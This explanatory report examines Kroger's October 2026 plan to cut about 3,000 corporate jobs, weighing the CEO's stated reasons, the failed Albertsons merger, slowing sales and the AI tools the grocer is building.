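# Kroger's plan to cut 3,000 corporate jobs as it expands its use of AI

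## What Kroger announced in October 2026

On Monday 12 October 2026 Kroger, the largest supermarket chain in the United States, told its staff that it would cut about 3,000 corporate jobs over the next three years. These are jobs in offices and support functions, not in stores, factories or warehouses. Kroger had about 8,200 corporate employees, so the plan cuts roughly 37% of those jobs. The chief executive, Greg Foran, announced the cuts in a memo, saying that Kroger's organisation had grown too heavy and that new technology was changing how work gets done. Several large news outlets gave only the second reason in their headlines, and called it artificial intelligence.

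### The company and its chief executive

Kroger, based in Cincinnati, Ohio, has 409,000 employees and more than 2,700 stores, according to ABC News' *Kroger to lay off 3K corporate employees over 3 years* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story. The AP calls it the largest "standalone" supermarket chain in the country, presumably because Walmart has a bigger share of the grocery market but also sells many other goods. Kroger trades under 20 brands, including Ralphs, Harris Teeter, Fred Meyer and King Soopers, in 35 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026). In its press release on Foran's appointment, Kroger said it serves more than 11 million customers a day. The company calls all its employees "associates", including both store and head-office staff.

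Foran had been in the job for eight months when he wrote the memo. He joined Walmart in 2011, ran its China business from 2012 to 2014 and then briefly its Asia business, and led the US division from 2014 to 2019, according to Chain Store Age's *Kroger names former Walmart exec as CEO*. He then ran Air New Zealand through the COVID-19 pandemic. He took over at Kroger on 9 February 2026, almost a year after Rodney McMullen resigned abruptly and a board member, Ron Sargent, became interim chief executive. Kroger had never before hired a chief executive from outside the company, according to *Kroger Plans to Appoint Ex-Walmart Executive Foran as CEO* (Torres and Kang, 2026).

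According to the AP, Foran focused on stores when he was at Walmart, cleaning them up, keeping goods in stock and improving the fresh produce. He also introduced online ordering and pickup. Given that history, it is not surprising that he looks to the head office for money to spend on stores.

### The memo

Kroger gave the memo to Business Insider and the trade publication Grocery Dive. Wells (2026) summarised it for Grocery Dive in *Kroger to cut 3K corporate jobs over the next 3 years*. Stan (2026) went through the memo's reasons in order in *Kroger will cut 37% of its corporate workforce*, written for the technology site The Next Web.

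Foran began by writing that Kroger has "more layers, more handoffs and more overhead than we need". A layer is a level of management between the chief executive and the shop floor. A handoff is the point at which one team passes work to another, and overhead is the cost of running the company that can't be attributed to a particular store or product. The three tend to grow together. For example, if a manager, a regional office and a separate pricing team must all approve an analyst's change to the price of a jar of sauce, each approval takes time and adds to salary costs. Foran's argument was about speed as well as cost. *Kroger to cut about over a third of employees* (Tilo, 2026) repeats a line that Bloomberg quoted from the memo: "Simplifying means making faster decisions and deploying more resources where they matter most."

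Foran then wrote that technology "is reshaping what's possible" and that "we must adapt and take advantage" of it. He said this required Kroger to take on new capabilities, reduce duplicated work, and examine "where work is best fit to be done".

Only the first item on that list is plainly about technology. Two teams may repeat each other's work because their software does not connect or because nobody merged them, and merging them does not require AI. The phrase about where work is best done is even vaguer. It could refer to another department, an outside supplier or an office in a cheaper country, and the passages that reporters quoted do not make clear which. The two reasons therefore overlap a good deal, and some of what Foran listed under technology would be called ordinary reorganisation at another company.

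"Technology" is also a broad term. Foran did not write "AI" in the passages that the AP, Grocery Dive and The Next Web quoted, and the word would equally cover a new accounting system with no AI in it. Reporters inferred the connection from the AI strategy that Kroger had published in September, which seems fair. If Foran did mean AI, the kind of AI could make a large difference to a head office. Generative AI produces text, code or images on request. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, using other software; Stan mentions agents that Kroger is building to help store teams decide which daily tasks come first. A generative tool that drafts a weekly sales report still needs a person to request the draft and check it, whereas an agent that collects the figures, writes the report and sends it out might replace the whole routine.

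Foran also wrote in the memo that the cuts would let Kroger keep investing in its frontline workers and move resources closer to customers in order to lower prices. Stan and Reuters both report this passage, but neither gives a sum for the savings. Sargent had likewise written of shifting "resources closer to our customers" when he cut nearly 1,000 corporate jobs in August 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Zawya, *Kroger is laying off fewer than 1,000 corporate associates, source says*. Foran presented the plan as a continuation of changes already under way ("Our business is becoming leaner, more focused and more competitive"), and Wells connects it to his goals from earlier in the year of lowering prices and competing better with Costco, Walmart and Amazon.

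### How large the cut is

The 3,000 jobs are 36.6% of Kroger's 8,200 corporate jobs, which rounds to 37%. According to Stan, Kroger gave Business Insider both the percentage and the total. If the company carries out the plan in full and adds no other corporate jobs, about 5,200 corporate employees will remain.

The 3,000 jobs are over a third of Kroger's corporate jobs but only 0.7% of its 409,000 employees. Both figures are correct, but either one alone is misleading. The headline of Tilo's article leaves out the word "corporate", so it reads as if Kroger is cutting over a third of all its employees, which would be more than 136,000 people. The article itself has the right number.

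Kroger has 8,200 corporate employees and some 2,700 stores, or about three office workers per store. After the cut it would have slightly fewer than two. Unless the number of stores falls sharply, the remaining staff will have to support nearly the same business, so Kroger will have to drop much of the office work, move it elsewhere or automate it.

Foran did not tell employees which of these he expects, or in what proportion. As Stan points out, the memo contains no figure for the roles that AI will replace. It also did not identify the roles that would be cut. Decisions about those would follow "in the coming months".

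The reports of the memo also give no timetable for the cuts within the three years. Cutting 1,000 jobs a year would remove 12% of the corporate workforce in the first year and 16% of the remaining staff in the third. Cutting 2,000 in the first year would remove almost a quarter of the corporate workforce before the end of 2027. Early cuts can rely only on reorganisation or tools that Kroger already has, while cuts in 2029 could rely on systems that nobody has built yet. A schedule would therefore give some indication of how much Foran is counting on AI.

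It is also unclear whether the 3,000 is a net or gross figure. Wells writes that Kroger will cut its corporate workforce "by" about 3,000 jobs, which suggests a net figure, the difference between the number of staff in 2026 and in 2029. In that case, Kroger could remove more than 3,000 jobs and create some new ones, for example in technology. If 3,000 is instead the total number of jobs removed, the workforce would shrink by less than that if Kroger also made new hires.

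### Roles and people

A role elimination is the removal of a position. It often leads to a layoff, which is the dismissal of the person who held that position, but that person may instead move to another job or may already have left.

In a hypothetical office of 100 people that has to cut 37 roles in three years, if five people a year resign or retire and aren't replaced, 15 roles go without a layoff. If another four people move to jobs in stores, 18 layoffs remain, about half of the 37. This assumes that the people who leave hold roles the company can do without, which is often untrue. Layoffs could fall close to zero if more people left each year, or come close to 37 if the company made the cuts faster.

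If the 3,000 role eliminations are a gross figure, Kroger would lay off at most about 3,000 people. The figure doesn't set a minimum, but the number of layoffs is above zero because Kroger sent out a first batch of layoff notices in November, according to *Kroger starts corporate job cuts* (Silverstein, 2026).

### How the news spread

Bloomberg reported the story first. Reuters followed the same day with a report that KSL published as *Kroger plans to eliminate 3,000 corporate roles*, and the AP covered it the next day. Other coverage included *Kroger plans to cut 3,000 corporate jobs* from Fox Business (Betz, 2026) and *Kroger plans to cut thousands of corporate jobs* from Ohio public radio (Weingartner, 2026). The headlines differ in how they describe what Kroger is cutting and the reason for it.

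| Report | Wording of the cut in the headline | Reason in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News (AP) | "lay off 3K corporate employees" | AI |
| KSL (Reuters) | "eliminate 3,000 corporate roles" | AI |
| Betz (Fox Business) | "cut 3,000 corporate jobs" | AI |
| Stan (The Next Web) | "cut 37% of its corporate workforce" | Technology |
| Wells (Grocery Dive) | "cut 3K corporate jobs" | None |
| Weingartner (Ohio public radio) | "cut thousands of corporate jobs" | None |
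| Tilo (Human Resources Director) | "cut about over a third of employees" | None |

The AP's "lay off" goes further than the memo's language as other reporters relayed it, which was about roles. Reuters kept to "roles".

None of the seven headlines mentions simplification, the reason Foran gave first, although Grocery Dive put his line about layers and handoffs directly below its headline. The headlines that give a reason name AI or technology. Two of the three that name AI come from news agencies, whose stories other outlets reprint, so the AI explanation probably reached the most readers.

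Reuters and the AP also worded their headlines carefully. Reuters wrote that Kroger is cutting jobs "as" it expands its use of AI, and the AP wrote "as" it leans into AI. The word can mean "because" or merely "while". Most people will probably read it as "because", and nothing Foran is known to have written rules that out, but the wording does not strictly mean that. In its opening sentence, the AP combined his two reasons by writing that Kroger is using more AI "to streamline operations", which makes AI the means of simplifying the organisation. The memo can be read that way, but Foran's first complaint, about layers and handoffs, makes sense without any reference to technology.

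Reuters mistakenly dated the earlier round of about 1,000 corporate job cuts to June 2025. Sargent's memo about them went out on 26 August, according to TTNews' *Kroger Cuts 1,000 Corporate Jobs After Merger Collapse*. Reuters also reported that Kroger had lowered its target for the year for identical sales, which are sales at stores and online operations that were also open a year earlier. The measure excludes growth from opening new stores, so it roughly shows whether existing ones are selling more, though rising prices also push it up. Kroger usually quotes it without fuel, and Kroger (2026) reported an increase of 2.9% on that basis for its 2025 financial year. A retailer that expects slower growth from its existing stores and also wants to lower its prices has a motive to spend less on its head office, whether or not AI can do any of the work.

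## Why Kroger wants a smaller head office

Kroger started cutting office jobs 20 months before Foran's memo, and in 2025 it gave reasons unrelated to AI. It had just lost a court fight over a merger meant to help it compete, and had put off cost cuts while waiting for the outcome. By the time Foran wrote to staff, sales growth had also nearly stopped.

### The merger that delayed the cuts

In October 2022 Kroger agreed to buy Albertsons, another large supermarket chain, for $24.6 billion. According to ABC News, it wanted the merger in order to compete better with its rivals. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, and the states of Washington and Colorado sued to stop the deal in 2024, arguing that it would raise prices and lower wages. Judges ruled against the merger in December 2024, and Albertsons promptly sued Kroger for a $600 million termination fee plus billions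 of dollars in legal fees and lost shareholder value. Kroger called the claims "baseless".

Kroger postponed other decisions while the merger bid was pending. It normally reviews each store's performance once a year, but Sargent told investors in June 2025 that it had deferred closures because of the merger, according to WYSU's *Kroger plans to close 60 stores nationwide* (2025). Arun Sundaram, an analyst at CFRA Research, told Kanatt and Roy of Reuters that the merger had delayed Kroger's business decisions in general. Kroger probably didn't want to close stores and lay people off while it was trying to persuade a court that the merger wouldn't hurt shoppers or workers. It probably also couldn't know which office jobs it would need, since the merged company would have two of most departments.

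Grocery Dive wrote in August 2025 that Kroger had held off on major cuts for nearly three years. The merger bid lasted about 26 months, but nearly three years passed between the original agreement and the large job cuts that August.

Before the corporate job cuts, Kroger said in June 2025 that it would close about 60 stores over 18 months, and it took a $100 million charge for the closures. It also planned to open 30 new stores. The 60 stores are about 2% of the chain, which looks more like a backlog of ordinary closures than a retreat.

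### Three rounds of office cuts in 2025

Kroger cut corporate jobs in February, March and August 2025. Reports of the three rounds are easy to mix up because the number 200 appears in all of them.

In early February, Kroger eliminated up to 200 jobs at three Cincinnati offices, according to Supermarket News' *Kroger to lay off some 200 corporate employees* (2025). The cuts included jobs in its technology division and at 84.51°, its subsidiary that analyzes loyalty-card data. In March it cut roughly 200 more jobs, all at 84.51°, according to WCPO's *Kroger launches new round of job cuts impacting roughly 200 downtown employees*. The largest round came on 26 August, when Kroger cut nearly 1,000 corporate jobs across the country, about 200 of them in Cincinnati, according to WHIO (2025). Reuters later misdated the August round to June, possibly because it confused the layoffs with the store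 closures.

Kroger cut just under 1,400 office jobs over three rounds in 2025. TTNews noted that the company refused at the time to disclose how many corporate employees it had. Adding the 1,400 to the 8,200 who remained in October 2026 gives about 9,600, so the three rounds may have removed around 15% of the corporate workforce. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores hiring and resignations in between. The cut Foran announced covers about twice as many jobs as the 2025 rounds.

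In 2025, Kroger explained its layoffs as a matter of priorities and cost. In February a spokesperson said the company was restructuring teams "to improve efficiency" and focusing on its main priorities, and unnamed insiders told the Cincinnati Business Courier that it was dropping or downgrading some projects. They also said the layoffs were unrelated to the failed merger. That may be true of the particular projects, but the layoffs came two months after the ruling against the merger, which suggests at least an indirect connection.

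Kroger made the March cuts as it created an e-commerce unit under Yael Cosset, its chief digital officer. Chain Drug Review's *Kroger announces corporate layoffs* treats the cuts as part of that launch, but WCPO reported at the time that the link was unclear. In August Sargent wrote that Kroger was simplifying its organisation and halting projects that did not help its core retail business. He promised to spend the savings on lower prices, new stores and more hours for store staff.

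None of the statements or memo passages that reporters quoted in 2025 mentions AI. AI may still have played a part, but a company that wanted to impress investors with its technology had little reason to hide it. Kroger also let go some of the kind of people it would need to build its own AI systems, both at 84.51° and in its Technology & Digital division. Grocery Dive concluded from more than a dozen LinkedIn posts that a sizable number of the August layoffs were in that division. The posts are weak evidence about proportions, because technology workers are probably more likely than payroll clerks to announce a layoff on LinkedIn.

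The end of Kroger's bid to merge with Albertsons explains the 2025 cuts better than poor sales do. Kroger now had to lower its costs without Albertsons, and it could make the cuts it had postponed. It had raised its sales forecast in June, and one laid-off technology employee told Grocery Dive that he was surprised because the company's online business was doing well.

Kroger had also trimmed its offices long before generative AI was a business tool. In December 2016 it offered early retirement to 2,000 corporate employees and did not plan to fill the jobs of those who accepted (Berenson, 2016, *Kroger Is Offering Early Retirement to 2,000 Employees*). Earlier that month it had lowered its profit forecast for the second time that year. McMullen, then chief executive, said that Kroger's way of working was to lower its costs and spend the money on what its customers cared about most. Foran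 made almost the same argument in his memo ten years later. The 2016 offer was voluntary, and so gentler than a layoff, and the 2,000 employees may not all have left, but the aim of moving money from offices to customers was the same.

### Slower sales and stronger rivals

Sales growth weakened between the August 2025 cuts and Foran's plan. In the second quarter of 2025, identical sales without fuel rose 3.4% from a year earlier, and Kroger raised its forecast again, according to Store Brands. Growth slowed to 2.6% in the third quarter (The Shelby Report, 2025) and to 2.4% in the fourth, by Kroger's own figures. It was 1.0% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal, and 0.2% in the second, which ended on 15 August (Kroger, 2026).

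On 11 September Kroger lowered its full-year sales growth forecast from 1–2% to 0.2–0.8%. *Kroger cuts sales outlook as online growth helps support earnings* (Nordqvist, 2026) attributes part of the weakness to medicine prices. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people, negotiated lower prices for ten drugs from January 2026. A pharmacy that sells the same number of pills at a lower price reports lower sales, even if it hasn't lost any customers. Kroger estimates that this takes 1.4 percentage points off its growth for the year. Without it, the forecast would be roughly 1.6–2.2%, which is still slow.

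However, the lower drug prices were already in force when Kroger issued its first 2026 forecast, so they probably aren't why it had to cut that forecast in September. They also wouldn't slow growth in the number of items sold. Foran told analysts that this growth had slowed since the start of the year because customers were short of money.

Profits were holding up better than sales. Kroger kept its forecast for adjusted earnings per share, and the figure for the second quarter rose from $1.04 to $1.09. Foran was cutting jobs at a profitable company, but one with little room to lower its prices. Kroger made an operating profit of $971 million on sales of $34.6 billion in that quarter, or 2.8 cents per dollar of sales. If it had sold the same goods for 1% less, it would have lost more than a third of that profit.

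Kroger's rivals make it hard for the company to avoid lowering its prices. Walmart draws shoppers who pick up groceries along with clothes, toys and other goods, and the AP describes it as a growing problem for traditional grocers. Aldi and Lidl are discount chains that keep costs down with small stores and a narrow range of mostly own-brand products. Costco sells in bulk to members who pay an annual fee, so it can accept thin margins on its goods. Amazon competes on home delivery. Each of them can beat Kroger on price or convenience for some part of the weekly shop. Kroger loses sales even if its customers keep shopping there but buy their detergent at Walmart and their meat at Costco.

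### Foran's diagnosis

Foran gave his own account of what had gone wrong at the Investor Update, a meeting in New York on 20 October 2026, eight days after the memo. Inklebarger (2026), in *Kroger bets on lower prices and simpler deals to drive growth*, reports that he named several problems:

- Kroger's operating costs had grown faster than its sales, which made it hard to lower prices and protect profit margins at once.
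- Promotions had become "overly complicated". Customers had to work too hard to get the discounts, and they came to think less well of Kroger's prices.
- Stores varied too much, and some were below the company's standards.
- Some large investments had not earned the expected returns, and Kroger had built too few new stores while competitors were expanding.

When margins are this thin, a small gap between sales growth and cost growth can greatly change profit. Suppose a grocer has $100 in sales, spends $77 on goods and $20 on operating costs, and keeps $3 in profit. If sales and spending on goods grow by 1% in a year while operating costs grow by 3%, profit falls 12%, to $2.63. After several years like that, the grocer would have little left to spend on lower prices.

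Of these complaints, the one about costs is the best argument for a smaller head office, but it doesn't show that the head office caused the problem. Operating costs also include rent, energy and the wages of store staff, who far outnumber office workers. Foran could be right about costs even if the offices account for only a small part of the increase. The complicated promotions are more plausibly an office problem, since office staff design them, and fewer layers of management might produce fewer overlapping discounts. Uneven stores need better managers, more staff hours or refurbishment, so cutting office jobs helps them only if Kroger spends the savings on those things.

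Foran was also still new to the job, and new chief executives have an incentive to criticize what they inherit. But his predecessor, Sargent, had already acknowledged in December 2025 that Kroger had put too little capital into stores because so much had gone into projects such as fulfillment centers, according to Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses, Plans Fulfillment Shift*.

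### The automated warehouses

Those fulfillment centers were Kroger's previous big investment in automation. In 2018 it partnered with Ocado, a British online grocer that supplies warehouse technology to other retailers. They planned 20 warehouses where robots would pick and pack online orders with the help of machine-learning software. The first opened in Monroe, Ohio, in 2021, according to a Grocery Dive timeline. Vans delivered the orders, in some areas through smaller depots called spokes.

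Kroger stopped adding sites in late 2023 to see whether the existing ones met its standards. It closed three spokes in spring 2024 and began a review of every site in September 2025. On 18 November it announced it would close warehouses in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, three of the eight it had built. The Maryland one had opened only in June 2023, according to Supply Chain Dive. Kroger also dropped plans for a warehouse in Charlotte, North Carolina, but kept five sites running and still intended to open one in Phoenix.

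Kroger expected a charge of about $2.6 billion. An AP story in Newsday attributes this to the closure of three warehouses. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Kroger (2025) also attributed it to the rest of the network, which it said was "not meeting financial expectations". Most of the charge was an impairment, an accounting entry that lowers the stated value of assets a company has already paid for. Kroger also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million in cash, as reported in Chain Store Age's *Kroger to pay $350 million to automation partner as it scales back*. Kroger's amended filing of December 2025 confirms that the charge included this payment.

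The charge pushed Kroger to an operating loss of $1.54 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In its full-year results, the company put the total at $2.5 billion, slightly below its estimate. Without the charge, operating profit for the year would have been about $4.4 billion instead of $1.9 billion.

According to Bisnow, the robotic warehouses lowered the cost of picking and packing, but Kroger did not deliver enough orders to cover the cost of driving them longer distances. A robotic warehouse costs nearly as much to own half empty as full, so it needs many customers close together. Sargent said the sites did better in dense areas with strong demand. Elsewhere, delivering from stores was quicker and cheaper, and Kroger could deliver within two hours from 97% of its stores.

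In Mistry's *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*, eMarketer analyst Suzy Davidkhanian blamed the closures on the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping. That can be only part of the explanation, because Kroger's online sales had grown faster than its same-store sales in nearly every quarter since early 2022. The online business still lost money, and customers were not ordering in the places or volumes that the warehouses needed.

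Office AI carries less of this risk in one respect, because canceling a software contract costs far less than abandoning a warehouse. But Kroger could still make the same kind of mistake. Speeding up one step of office work saves little if it makes the next step take longer, just as cheap packing saved little when delivery was expensive.

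## The AI systems Kroger is building and the work they affect

Kroger (2026) presented its AI strategy on 22 September at Groceryshop, a trade conference in Las Vegas, just under three weeks before Foran's memo. Most of the systems reporters described serve shoppers or store staff. A few could take over work from corporate employees, but reporters gave much less detail about those.

Kroger said it aimed to serve customers better, make associates' work easier and strengthen business results, according to the AP story in KIRO 7's *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (2026). Stan, citing Fortune, lists tools that forecast demand, personalise savings, and help customers plan meals and fill a cart within their budget. Kroger is also building agents for store teams and offers AI training to more than 400,000 employees. The Reuters report published by KSL added that the strategy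 includes models to "manage workflows", but did not say whose.

Forecasting and personalised offers rely on predictive models, which retailers used long before generative AI. These models use past records to estimate numbers such as next Saturday's sales or the chance that a shopper will use a coupon. In mid-2025 Sargent called faster work on AI "a natural step" for a company with Kroger's history in machine learning, according to the business school IMD. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) noted that by September AI came up routinely on Kroger's earnings calls. The change in 2026 was that Kroger's chief executive gave technology as a reason for cutting jobs.

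### Forecasting and ordering

A demand forecast estimates how much of each product a store will sell. Ordering software then calculates how much to buy, given what the store already has. Kroger's system presumably works much like those of other large retailers. The example below uses invented numbers and does not describe Kroger's actual software.

Suppose a store must decide on Thursday how many boxes of strawberries it needs for Saturday. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it starts Saturday with none and throws away whatever is left that night.

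1. **Forecast.** The model looks at past sales, the price, planned promotions and the weather. The store sells 40 boxes on a normal Saturday. A discount from $4 to $3 usually raises sales by half, to 60, and hot weather adds another 10%, for a forecast of 66.
2. **Order size.** The store pays $2 a box, so it loses $2 on each box it throws away and misses $1 of profit on each box it could have sold but didn't have. A standard rule is to order enough that the chance of meeting all demand equals the cost of being one box short, divided by that cost plus the cost of having one box too many. Here that is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 boxes, the store should order about 60.
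3. **Purchase.** Strawberries come in cases of 12 in this example, so the store orders five cases. The software adds up the orders from all the stores that a warehouse serves, and a buyer gets the fruit from growers.

The store orders less than it expects to sell because waste costs it more than a missed sale. But a shopper who finds no strawberries may do the whole week's shopping at Walmart. If Kroger counts that risk as another $3 of lost profit per missing box, the fraction rises to 4 ÷ 6, or two thirds, and the right order is about 72 boxes. The forecast stays the same. The extra case depends on how much a disappointed customer matters, which someone in the company has to judge.

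Without such software, an analyst would estimate the effect of the discount from last year's promotions, and a department manager in the store would write the order. A buyer would total the orders and agree on a price with growers. Software can take over most of the estimating and ordering, as well as the totaling. It helps less with negotiating, or with finding other fruit when frost destroys a crop.

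Better forecasting mainly reduces food waste and empty shelves. The savings in office wages are probably small by comparison, because no large team of analysts was making these forecasts by hand. If each of 2,700 stores carries 30,000 products, the company needs 81 million separate forecasts. Stores previously relied on simple rules and their managers' experience.

The software's mistakes can also create office work. If someone moves the strawberry discount forward a week and forgets to update the system, the model forecasts 44 boxes instead of 66. If the store sells out at two in the afternoon, its records leave out what customers would have bought later, so the next forecast will be too low unless the model corrects for the hours with no stock. Theft causes a similar problem for products that keep longer. If thieves take all 30 jars on a shelf, the records still show 30, so the software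 orders none and the shelf stays empty. Analysts have to find and fix such errors, though an AI agent could plausibly do some of the searching.

IMD reports that predictive analytics and automation helped Kroger reduce waste, control its inventory and keep products on the shelves. According to Digital Commerce 360, Sargent told investors in March 2026 that AI had made pricing more competitive, sped up deliveries and reduced shrink, which is stock lost to theft, damage and error. Neither account quantifies these gains. Even large reductions in lost stock or delivery times would not show that Kroger needs fewer people in its offices.

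### Personalised savings

Kroger's loyalty programme links purchases to the households that made them. Kroger's subsidiary 84.51° applies machine learning to those records to group shoppers and choose promotions and product recommendations for them, according to Harvard's *Kroger*. For example, a household that buys cereal every week but has stopped buying coffee might get a coffee coupon.

The main risk is that Kroger gives discounts to people who would have paid full price. A model based only on how many customers use a coupon will tend to select these people, because regular coffee buyers are the most likely to use a coffee coupon. To find out whether a coupon brings in extra sales, Kroger has to withhold it from some similar households and compare the two groups.

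This is why one of the few large numbers Kroger has published is little help in judging how well its models work. Cosset, then its chief information officer, said in a release from Kroger (2023) that investment in data and innovation had saved customers $1.4 billion in the previous year. That figure doesn't measure how many of those customers would have bought the same goods anyway, or how many office hours the technology saved.

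Personalisation may also work against Foran's goal of simpler promotions. He complained in October that Kroger's had become too complicated, and giving different households different offers can make it harder for shoppers to know what the store charges. Kroger also sells advertising, and Sargent told investors in March that more online customers bring more data and "more value for our advertising brands". But those brands want shoppers to see their products even when a cheaper one would suit them better.

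These models affect the office staff who plan promotions and write marketing material. Planners who once picked one offer for all customers in a region can now set a budget and let the software distribute the coupons. Cosset told Drug Store News in January 2024 that Kroger was already using AI for "more relevant creative marketing content". Generative AI is good at writing many versions of a short advertisement, so marketing is one of the areas where Kroger is more likely to need fewer people. In the same interview, Cosset described AI as a resource to improve human connections, "not replace them", but this referred to relationships with customers and employees and wasn't a promise to keep every job.

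### The shopping assistants

Kroger has worked with at least two outside companies on shopping assistants. In 2025 it was among the first grocers to adopt one from Instacart, a grocery delivery company it has worked with since 2017, according to Grocery Dive. The tool, called Cart Assistant, suggests meals and fills online baskets for people using Kroger's iPhone app, according to Chain Store Age's *Kroger introduces in-store agentic AI shopping with Instacart*. Kroger also uses Instacart's Caper Carts, shopping carts with built-in AI, in some stores.

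In January 2026 Kroger announced a larger project with Google, which would supply a meal assistant and a shopping assistant based on its Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) gives the example of a customer asking for vegan tomato soup. The assistant produces a recipe and a list of ingredients, which the customer can add to the cart with one click. It chooses products using Kroger's own data and the current range, prices and availability. The lookup matters because a language model's training data doesn't include what a store has in stock today.

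Kroger made its AI Shopping Assistant available on all its websites and apps in July. According to Kroger (2026), customers can ask it to plan a week of meals within a budget, or give it a photo of a handwritten list or a link to a recipe, and it finds the products and fills a cart. The July announcement does not mention Google, but the assistant does what the January announcement described, so it is presumably the same project.

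Cosset reasoned that Kroger had given shoppers ever more products and delivery options, and that they struggle more as the choice grows, according to CIO Dive. An assistant could help them choose, but it can misread handwriting or suggest a product that sold out an hour earlier. Those mistakes are annoying, but missing an allergen in a recipe is much worse. The customer checks the cart, and may do so less carefully after the first ten orders go well.

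The assistants replace hardly any corporate work, because shoppers used to plan meals and fill baskets themselves. They may add office work for a while, since someone has to maintain the product data and test the answers. If they succeed, Kroger gains sales, but its advantage over other grocers may not last. Albertsons also works with Google, as well as OpenAI and the data company Databricks, according to CIO Dive.

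### Tools for store staff

The employee tool with the most published detail is Sage, an assistant Kroger developed with IBM. Workers use it on their phones to check shifts, request time off, see pay stubs and ask about company policies. Store leaders use it to see shift changes, time-off approvals and up-to-date labour data. According to CIO Dive, IBM's lead partner for Kroger told a January 2026 conference panel that Sage combines conversational and generative AI with agents that carry out whole workflows.

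Kroger started designing Sage in early 2024. Five months later it could handle 30 kinds of tasks. By January 2026 it could handle more than 95, and up to 150,000 associates, over a third of Kroger's employees, were using it. These are good adoption numbers, but they don't measure how much time Sage saves or how often it gives wrong answers about pay.

Suppose each of the 150,000 users asks Sage one question a month that would otherwise have taken a corporate employee five minutes to answer. That would save 12,500 hours of office work a month, or about 78 full-time jobs at 160 hours each, which is less than 3% of the planned cut. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be several times higher if employees ask more often. It could also be much lower, because many of them would have asked their store manager or searched the shared drives that Kroger's vice president of human resources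 mentioned on the panel.

Google also supplies software that analyses customers' calls to stores to identify what callers want, so that Kroger can find and fix problems earlier. If hundreds of people call one store to ask when its pharmacy closes, Kroger can put the hours somewhere easier to find. The software saves time only if someone acts on such findings, and most of the savings go to the store staff who answer the phone. A few corporate employees may no longer have to compile complaints. The software could also misidentify why people call, especially when the line is bad or a caller raises several problems.

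The agents that rank daily tasks use a similar idea to two existing apps, My Day and Store Walk. Deloitte's *A new day for the night shift*, a supplier's own account, describes how the apps turn live data into task lists for night crews and store managers. When a truck is late, the night manager needs to know which products will be delayed and how many people will still be in the store to shelve them. An agent could move the crew to another aisle and put the delayed goods on the morning shift's list.

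Rankings depend heavily on what the software can measure. The data includes stock levels and delivery times but usually not sticky floors or confused customers, so a store team that follows the list too closely could neglect work that shoppers notice. An experienced manager can overrule the list if Kroger allows it.

These agents might also affect head office and regional jobs. Retail head offices and regional managers commonly send stores instructions about promotions, displays and product recalls, then check that stores have followed them. An agent that ranks the instructions and records the results could take over part of that coordination. This is the most direct way a store tool could help Foran remove layers of management, but Stan describes the agents only as help for store teams.

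### 84.51° and the new head of AI

Most of Kroger's AI work now comes under Milen Mahadevan, who has led the company's subsidiary 84.51° since 2020. He joined the customer-data company dunnhumby in 2000 and came to Kroger when it acquired dunnhumby's US business in 2015, according to Daily Research News' *Former dunnhumby Man to Lead AI Integration for Kroger* (2026).

In March 2026 Kroger made him its first chief data and AI officer, reporting to Cosset. He kept his job at 84.51°, took charge of the data and AI platform and of customer technology, and was to lead all the company's data and AI teams once Kroger merged them. A spokesperson said he would develop agents that "reinvent how we operate as an enterprise", Grocery Dive reported. That goal is much broader than a shopping assistant and includes office work.

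Merging the teams could itself remove jobs. If analysts in three departments each produce a weekly sales report from slightly different data, a single team can produce one report with fewer people. Kroger could fairly call this part of its AI programme, since AI systems need consistent data, even though the saving would come from the merger.

Mahadevan also took over a smaller organisation, since 84.51° had lost jobs in two of the 2025 rounds of cuts. Kroger may have cut people whose skills it no longer needed and kept those who could build AI systems, but the order of events fits equally well with Kroger making the cuts first and settling on its AI plans later.

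Under Mahadevan, Kroger launched a training programme called an "AI driver's license" to teach associates new skills and responsible use of AI. In a trade-press interview that 84.51° excerpted, chief information officer Jim Clendenen said that everyone hears about AI "but few people really understand what it means". The programme is open to everyone, so it is mostly for store staff, since corporate employees are only 2% of the workforce. Kroger offers the training to more than 400,000 people, but that figure doesn't measure how many have taken it or whether they work differently afterwards.

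### AI for office work

Evidence of AI in Kroger's offices is limited. 84.51° describes its senior vice president for data science and AI, Kristin Foster, as applying generative AI to work ranging from HR workflows to product search. Blake (2026), in *Kroger Cuts 3,000 Corporate Jobs Amid AI Expansion*, writes that the September strategy covered "back-office workflows" and used models from Kroger and other companies. Blake writes for a small AI news site, so this account deserves less weight than the Reuters report, but it is consistent with Reuters' mention of workflows.

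An HR "workflow" can include many tasks. When a store hires a cashier, someone has to check the application, arrange an interview, send a contract, set up payroll and assign training. Generative AI can draft the letters, while an agent could go through the whole sequence and involve a person only for problems such as a missing document. That could save a lot of work at a company with over 400,000 employees, many of them in jobs with high turnover. If nobody checks the agent's work, it could also reject good applicants or pay people late on a large scale.

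Software development is another likely area, since Kroger has a technology division and any company can buy AI coding tools. Reuters and Stan don't mention such tools in their summaries of the strategy, or any for accounting, legal work or property management. That is only weak evidence that Kroger doesn't use them, because a company speaking at a grocery conference will naturally talk about shopping assistants and has little reason to announce an ordinary subscription to a coding or office assistant.

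Grocers in general still seemed to be preparing for AI agents in July 2026. In *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*, Wells (2026) reported that experts advised grocers to use technology partners to relieve operational problems in the short term while preparing for operations run by agents. Kroger's finance chief, David Kennerley, had told analysts in March that the company had "significant investment dollars" for AI in 2026 and beyond but was still "at the early stages".

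### Whose work the tools change

The table sorts the systems by the people whose daily work they change most. The last column is inferred from what each tool does, because Kroger has not said which office tasks it expects the tools to replace.

| System | Whose work changes most | Office work it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Store staff who place orders, analysts, buyers | Adjusting forecasts and totalling orders |
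| Personalised savings | Shoppers, promotion planners, marketers | Choosing offers and writing advertisements |
| Shopping assistants | Shoppers | Very little |
| Call analysis | Store staff | Compiling complaints |
| Sage | Store staff and store managers | Answering questions about pay, shifts and policy |
| Task-ranking agents | Store staff and store managers | Sending instructions to stores and following up |
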